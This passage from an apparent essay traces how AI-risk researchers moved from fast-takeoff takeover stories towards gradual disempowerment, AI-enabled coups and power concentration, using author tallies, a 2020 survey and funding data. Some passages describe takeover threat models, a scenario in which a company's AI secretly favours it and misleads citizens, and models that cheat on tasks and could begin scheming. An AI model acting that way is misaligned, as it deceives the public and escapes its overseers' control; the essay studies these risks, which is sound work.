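| Eleven authors plus Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Kasirzadeh | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

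Lowering the threshold for an insider from five years to three could reclassify Ammann and Finnveden. Ammann's classification depends on exactly when she helped start her research programme. Finnveden's paper on lock-in came out in 2022, between two and a quarter and three and a quarter years before the coup report. Duvenaud would stay a newcomer even if his interview with Gates counted as his entry, because it took place a few days less than three years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson would also stay a newcomer, unless something he published before April 2022 counts as work on catastrophic risk.

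Kulveit and Douglas shared first authorship, so the lead-author count depends on which of them represents the paper. If it is Douglas, the four lead authors include one steady gradualist and one author nobody can classify.

Whether newcomers wrote the new stories depends on how we count. They are the largest group among the eleven authors, but when each text counts equally, insiders get more than twice as much weight as newcomers, and three of the four lead authors were insiders. Adding the people who wrote about structural and accumulative risk, who all look like newcomers, brings newcomers to half of the total. Also adding Drago and Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, would make it nine out of sixteen.

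Every row has a zero for changed minds, but the evidence for it is limited. Only Christiano, Kulveit and Davidson left a dated statement about takeoff before their stories. Critch, Krueger and the three unclassified authors might once have expected a fast takeoff without saying so in public. If all five did, people who changed their minds would be the largest group. The evidence shows only that between zero and five of the eleven changed their minds.

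Only Christiano is known to have changed his estimate, raising his probability of a fast takeoff after his 2019 post.

### People who said they had changed their minds

The clearest admission of a changed mind comes from a researcher who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC and wrote none of the four texts. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, published in early 2024, LawrenceC wrote "I used to believe pretty strongly in MIRI-style fast take-off", referring to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2018 LawrenceC would have given less than a 30% chance to the slow takeoff that Christiano described.

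LawrenceC had thought that AI would need many separate insights, which made both a sudden takeoff and a long wait seem likely. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, suggested that simply training larger models would achieve a lot. LawrenceC then expected a more gradual takeoff that would begin sooner, and moved the expected date for human-level AI from the 2050s to 2035 or earlier.

The new forecast also changed which dangers LawrenceC thought important. In 2018 LawrenceC imagined two main outcomes: either a misaligned AI would instantly defeat humanity, or everyone would live in abundance. By 2024 LawrenceC considered misuse a bigger risk than before, largely because "now there is more time for powerful AIs to be misused". This is consistent with the idea that people turned to other dangers because they had stopped expecting a fast takeoff.

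One reader replied that the post could almost summarize how people working on existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area had changed their views over the previous five to ten years. LawrenceC agreed that this seemed right, "at least directionally". Both were describing people they knew, and neither offered a survey. If they were right, many people changed their minds without writing any of the famous stories.

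Ben Garfinkel also changed his mind. He said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he "no longer" found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still thought AI safety and governance were high priorities. His view had probably changed by 2019, because he recorded the podcast interview about a year before its release in 2020. One of his doubts was about the sudden arrival of a superhuman system, but not all of them concerned takeoff.

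Garfinkel's case also shows a weakness in the five-year rule. He had been in the field for only a few years when he changed his mind, so the rule counts him as a newcomer. It would do the same for anyone who entered the field, accepted Bostrom's argument and dropped it four years later. Some of the four newcomers among the eleven authors could have done this.

Kulveit guessed that few researchers admit to changing their minds because their feelings about continuity come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science. One new result rarely moves them much, he thought, since clever people can usually reinterpret it to fit what they already believe. His example was Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were still far apart in late 2021 after years of discussion. A commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff speeds at all between Christiano's 2018 essay and the 2021 debate, which would weaken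 the example. LawrenceC is a counterexample, because a few years of results led to a large change of view, though these were the first years of a doctorate, when opinions may be easier to change.

### People who kept expecting a decisive lead

If gradualists wrote more of the new stories, that is informative only if people with other views wrote fewer. Daniel Kokotajlo is a good comparison because he kept arguing that one project might gain a decisive advantage. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* came out in 2019, the same year as Christiano's post.

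*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which Samuel Martin wrote partly after conversations with Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which this could happen without a jump. Leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but keep using everybody else's. The best project starts a year ahead, and spies and leaks reduce its lead to six months. By then, technology is advancing so fast that six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, and the leader might be able to take over the world.

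In December 2020, Kokotajlo criticised Christiano's four-year test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thought the date that mattered was the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this might come before the economy speeds up at all. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be well worth the money to a political faction but would be too expensive to replace an accountant. Automating the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than ordinary workers, as well as time to build factories and design products.

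Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thought it was already fairly clear whose culture would prevail. But world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter added that economists have found that major inventions, such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, can even reduce output at first, while businesses reorganise around them.

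Christiano wasn't convinced. Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because developers would turn AI into products much faster than companies had with earlier technologies. That would leave time to use each generation of AI before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo found this explanation helpful but kept his position.

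Although Kokotajlo took the other side on takeoff, his essay contains much of what the new stories describe. He said the point of no return would probably be a period in which "we gradually lose influence over the future", rather than a single day. He suggested that AI persuasion tools might damage society's ability to think clearly about AI. He also doubted that rivalry between AI systems would protect people, since European empires had fought one another while conquering other peoples. He described the people running a company or government project using their AI to win an argument against those worried about safety.

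Alexander's case was similar to Kokotajlo's. He had already accepted Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff when he wrote about multipolar traps in 2014. Expecting a fast takeoff or a decisive lead therefore didn't stop people from thinking about competition or a slow loss of influence, but it did affect what they treated as the main danger. Alexander wanted a single superintelligence to end the competition, while Kokotajlo thought most of the risk lay in scenarios where people lost control before growth sped up.

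Kokotajlo still expected AI to advance almost as fast as before. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, he and four co-authors imagined AI going from automating programming to superintelligence within a year, with one American company in the lead. In a report on coups published the same month, Davidson also thought AI would probably go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. Their most famous texts were nevertheless about different disasters.

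### Did people change, or did the field let in others?

The philosopher William MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's argument. Martin took this to mean that the new arguments shared little with the old ones except their conclusion, and he wrote his 2020 post partly in response. He thought that, if this was true, the field was nearly as confused about basic questions as it had been ten years earlier. He believed instead that researchers had kept their basic assumptions and had only become less confident that progress would be discontinuous.

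Martin's case depends on separating two claims that people often confuse. One is that an AI as capable as a human researcher could improve itself, so progress would be very fast once it existed. The other is that progress would be slow until then and suddenly accelerate. The old argument supports the first claim but not the second. If human-level AI can speed up research a great deal, a slightly weaker AI can probably speed it up somewhat, and so on back to the present. If so, growth rises steadily, and human-level AI arrives sooner than it would after a long slow period.

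An argument for a sudden acceleration needs a special reason, and Martin found two kinds in the history of technology. Few people were working on aeroplanes, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Atomic bombs don't work at all until every part is in place. Guns followed the more usual course, starting out worse than crossbows and improving over centuries. AI attracts too much investment to be like early flight, so the argument depends on whether intelligence has a threshold like the atomic bomb's. Martin thought this was hard to judge and saw no clear reason to expect such a threshold.

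Christiano fits this reading well. Martin quoted him as saying that nearly everyone in AI safety agreed that progress would probably have exploded by the time human-level AI existed, and that they disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. Somebody could move from Bostrom's story towards Christiano's by changing a single probability. LawrenceC's post describes roughly this change. (Many of those who prepared for a jump may never have thought it likely, so they could have made the same move without abandoning any belief.)

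But Martin was writing about people who worried that AI would have the wrong goals. His reading doesn't explain why Dafoe worried about nuclear deterrence or why Davidson worried about dictators, since neither danger follows from a lower probability of a jump. Davidson himself explained that he was optimistic about alignment.

A reader of Adamczewski's post on the shift in arguments suggested that the field's boundaries had moved. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main risk was bad people using AI, the reader wrote. They may be neither new nor newly outspoken, but now "they're inside the fence more than before". The reader also doubted that the old and new arguments divided neatly by whether they assumed sudden growth. Some early writers worried about whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its values, a worry that doesn't depend on sudden growth. Arms races are supposed to be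 a newer concern, but people race partly because they expect sudden growth to reward whoever is first.

Several careers support this view. Dafoe had studied wars between great powers before he wrote about AI, and Kasirzadeh came from AI ethics. Hanson was already arguing for gradual progress in 2008, and Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano.

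The field also grew. LawrenceC guessed that about 20 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2018, and between 300 and 1,000 by early 2024. If that is roughly right, at most 7% of the researchers in 2024 could have been there in 2018. If the nine people who wrote the two 2025 texts were a random sample, we would expect fewer than one of them to have been in the field that long. At least two, Kulveit and Krueger, had published on AI risk by the end of 2018, which isn't surprising, since well-known texts tend to come from experienced people. But because the field grew so much, almost any group of authors in 2025 would have included many newcomers, so a large number of them is weak evidence of a new way of thinking.

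The reader's idea fits the coup report less well, since neither Davidson nor Finnveden had been studying coups outside the field. Critch doesn't fit either reading. He had been in the field since 2012, and he said he turned to multipolar risks because he expected other people to neglect them.

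## Why the stories gained attention when they did

Noah Smith blogged in 2014 about rulers who no longer need people, but 80,000 Hours did not rank that danger among the world's most pressing problems until 2025. So the date a story was written and the date other researchers took it up may need different explanations.

### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 answered. Earlier surveys had covered how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people to suppose that it had caused one, and to divide the probability among the ways it could have happened. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave war a 20% share, would be putting the chance of an AI catastrophe through war at 2%. Alexander wrote about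 the survey a year later in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

The survey described five scenarios: the single-AI takeover that most readers remember from *Superintelligence*, one scenario from each of the two parts of Christiano's 2019 post, a war that AI helped to cause, and deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were higher because a few people were very sure of one scenario, but the average for the single hostile AI was still only 15% to 18%. The survey took place seven months before Critch published the production web and more than four years before the two 2025 texts.

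The median respondent gave half the probability to the three stories in which misaligned AI takes control, so war, misuse and all the other stories without an AI takeover already received about as much.

Respondents disagreed a great deal. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Answers were 9 to 18 percentage points from the average, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. They also weren't confident in their answers, with the median respondent choosing 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as dice odds).

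Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had no published account. Many researchers therefore believed in dangers that no well-known text described. Clarke and his colleagues published only shortened results, so it isn't clear whether those dangers included coups or a gradual loss of influence. If they did, the later authors were partly writing down what colleagues already feared.

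### How the stories spread

Before Kulveit and colleagues published their disempowerment argument, Mowshowitz had been making the argument "for a while now, with little success", as he put it. He called it the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to make AI do what they want and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they still have to keep control of a world in which AI does almost everything better than they do. Mowshowitz hoped that a more formal and credible paper would persuade people.

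The first response to the paper discouraged him, because he thought Tyler Cowen's reply wrongly assumed that people would own every AI system and therefore control it. But other researchers soon followed up on the paper, which suggests that a formal version with six named authors drew attention that blog posts had not.

Richard Ngo, who had questioned Christiano's story in 2019, called for a broader change in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the published version of a talk he gave in Boston in 2024. He divided the history of AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they founded organisations, including OpenAI and the safety team at DeepMind. In the third, which he associated with ChatGPT, open letters and government summits, their work began to affect national politics.

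Ngo thought a movement with that much influence could do serious harm if it didn't understand politics. His example was environmentalism, which he blamed for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He thought people worried about AI might similarly centralise control over it for safety's sake, which would make it easier for an AI to take over. He asked safety researchers to think about who holds power, as researchers studying coups already did, but he didn't describe a new catastrophe.

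Forethought, which published the coup report, started in mid-2024 and introduced itself in early 2025. It grew out of shared documents and a series of seminars. In its announcement, *Forethought*, the group named as its models the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, neither of which still exists. Davidson, one of its four cofounders, told AXRP that "we aspire to be considered a successor to FHI". Some of the apparently new interest is therefore the older kind of research continuing under another name. Bostrom was writing about competition and singletons at Oxford twenty years earlier.

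The influence of Forethought's report on 80,000 Hours is unusually easy to trace. In *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile for people choosing a career, 80,000 Hours notes that the profile is largely based on the report. It later published a longer profile, *Extreme power concentration*. In *Donate*, Forethought reported that extreme power concentration was now second on 80,000 Hours' list of problems, and that 80,000 Hours had named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the ranking. Forethought was asking for money when it wrote this, but the note in the shorter profile supports the claim of influence.

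80,000 Hours also combined several of these stories into one. In its fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029, and rivals follow within months. The American government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council on which Apex holds three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. Apex's systems advise the council and secretly favour Apex. When citizens ask their own, weaker AI about a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's AI computing power, it tells them the merger is good for the nation. By 2035 the executives could seize control but don't need to.

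The early lead and the hidden loyalties come from the coup report. Drago and Laine worried about the tax revenue mechanism, as did Kulveit and colleagues. 80,000 Hours wrote that the experts it consulted disagreed about whether wealth, seizures of power or damage to public understanding mattered most. 80,000 Hours itself was most worried about all three together.

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, listed five kinds of bad outcome in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of smaller failures with no single cause. He guessed that if AI turned out very badly, it would be in the last of these ways.

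In Barak's example, voters blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies keep it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the government stops companies from releasing new models. After that, only the laboratories and the security services have the best systems. China begins its own secret programme, rumours spread, and one side decides to strike while it has a temporary lead. Barak compared this to the First World War, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had done seven years earlier, and his story is very close to their idea of structural risk.

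### People and money

By 2024, the Future of Life Institute was offering money for projects on concentrated power through *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. 80,000 Hours wrote that it knew of only one public round of grants, probably this one, but added that private money was also available. The next large call was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. Forethought gave its own figures in *Research on how to navigate the transition* and *2025 Fundraiser* (2025).

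| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute's programme | Up to $4 million, 13 projects |
| September 2025 | People working on AI-driven power concentration, according to 80,000 Hours | A few dozen, fewer full-time |
| Late 2025 | Money Forethought raised in the previous 12 months | $5.2 million |
| 2026 | Forethought's planned budget | $4.1 million to $5.1 million, for about 13 to 16 full-time staff |
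| Mid-2026 | Longview's typical grant | $100,000 to $2 million a year |

Forethought's staff figure overstates how many people worked on coups, because the group also planned research on the character of AI systems, on making deals with them and on who should govern space. One researcher guessed in 2026 that perhaps a dozen people in the world worked full-time on extreme power concentration. That is at most 4% of the 300 to 1,000 people LawrenceC estimated were working on AI safety in early 2024.

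80,000 Hours advised most people to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it, because a clumsy effort could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. Longview wrote that too few people worked on the problem directly, and offered to pay for training, sabbaticals and career changes.

### Did people expect a slower takeoff?

If researchers took up these stories because they had come to expect a slower takeoff, their forecasts should have changed first, and the people promoting the stories should mention the change. The 2020 survey gives this explanation some support, because 69% of those who answered had lowered their probability of the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that the drop might not reflect a change in views about takeoff, since respondents might have come to think that some other disaster would happen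 first.

That figure fits LawrenceC's account of how views had moved. It suggests that many readers changed their minds, but it describes 2020, and most of the institutional interest came in 2025.

By then the groups promoting the stories were saying nearly the opposite. Forethought said it would focus more than other groups on explosive growth and short timelines, and thought AI would most likely start doing most AI research in two to eight years. 80,000 Hours listed a weak or absent intelligence explosion among the reasons power might stay widely spread, so a slower takeoff would make it less worried. Longview thought hard-to-reverse steps towards concentrated power could come within five years.

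Barak fits the explanation better. He found *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because it relies less on a sudden jump. But he also expected radical changes in a short time, and he didn't cite slow progress as his reason for fearing a hot mess.

### Did new organisations and money come first?

If this explanation is right, funders and institutes should have appeared before the famous texts and paid for them. The dates partly fit, since the Future of Life Institute reviewed proposals in July and October 2024, before both 2025 texts came out. But the projects it described were of a different kind, including investigative journalism about AI companies' lobbying, guidance on antitrust cases that affect national security, and ways to stop people removing the safeguards from open models.

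Forethought existed before the coup report, but Davidson and Finnveden had done most of the research at Open Philanthropy, and the seminars came before Forethought. Raising money wasn't easy either. The group began with two wealthy donors. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, its leader wrote that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, recommended Forethought to other donors. Good Ventures, a foundation that Coefficient advises, had decided that the group didn't fit its preferences.

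New organisations explain how the coup story spread much better than how it began. 80,000 Hours took it directly from Forethought, and the safety researcher Ethan Perez wrote that Forethought's work had led him and some of his collaborators to new areas of research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave Forethought money because people he respected thought well of it, though he admitted he hadn't read much of its work.

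Another commenter on the same fundraising page asked what evidence showed how likely the coup scenarios were, and whether the proposed safeguards would reduce the risk. The commenter argued that podcast audiences and influence among fellow researchers don't show that anybody is safer. They don't show that the story is true either, because a small group of people who read and fund one another can quickly make an idea prominent, whatever its merits.

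### Did better AI make the stories believable?

If so, interest should grow after impressive new systems appear, and writers should point to those systems, as they often do. Ngo associated his third wave with ChatGPT, and Longview asked applicants to plan for AI well beyond the level of mid-2026. Barak cited the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages, which he took as proof that current models can carry out long plans.

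Better AI should make people worry more about every danger, including the old one, but Barak's essay suggests why it might draw more attention to the newer stories. He argued that current models mostly show what he called bounded misalignment, meaning that they may cheat on a task or ignore an obvious limit but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal of their own. Someone who has watched capable systems fail this way may worry less about Bostrom's treacherous turn and more about the people giving the orders.

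Davidson's optimism about alignment had led him in the same direction. Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for why attention moved towards human power in particular. But it depends on the failures staying bounded, and Barak wrote that scheming could still emerge in more capable models. It also doesn't fit the dates closely, since more than two years passed between the release of ChatGPT and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

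### Did politics do it?

Most of the work behind the new stories began too early to be explained by Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 and the growing worries about American democracy. Ngo gave his talk in 2024, Davidson and Finnveden were already studying coups that year, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for proposals before the November election. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in the month of the inauguration, so most of it must have been written earlier.

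Politics may still have brought the stories more readers, from an audience much larger than the field itself. In August 2025 Davidson said that many commentators thought democratic checks were weakening in the United States, and he mentioned Trump's friction with the army over using soldiers against protesters. Readers who replied to Ngo's essay brought up Elon Musk's efforts to cut the federal government. One of them wrote that almost every left-leaning community they followed was worried about AI concentrating power, including people who doubted that AI would transform the world.

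These writers also have reasons to keep quiet about politics. Longview refused to fund partisan proposals. Davidson recommended talking about "system integrity" and the rule of law, because "coup" sounds like an accusation. 80,000 Hours thought "power grabs" more provocative than "power concentration" and used the milder phrase in the title of its longer profile. A writer influenced by events in Washington might therefore barely mention them in print, so the dates are better evidence of that influence than what the writers said.
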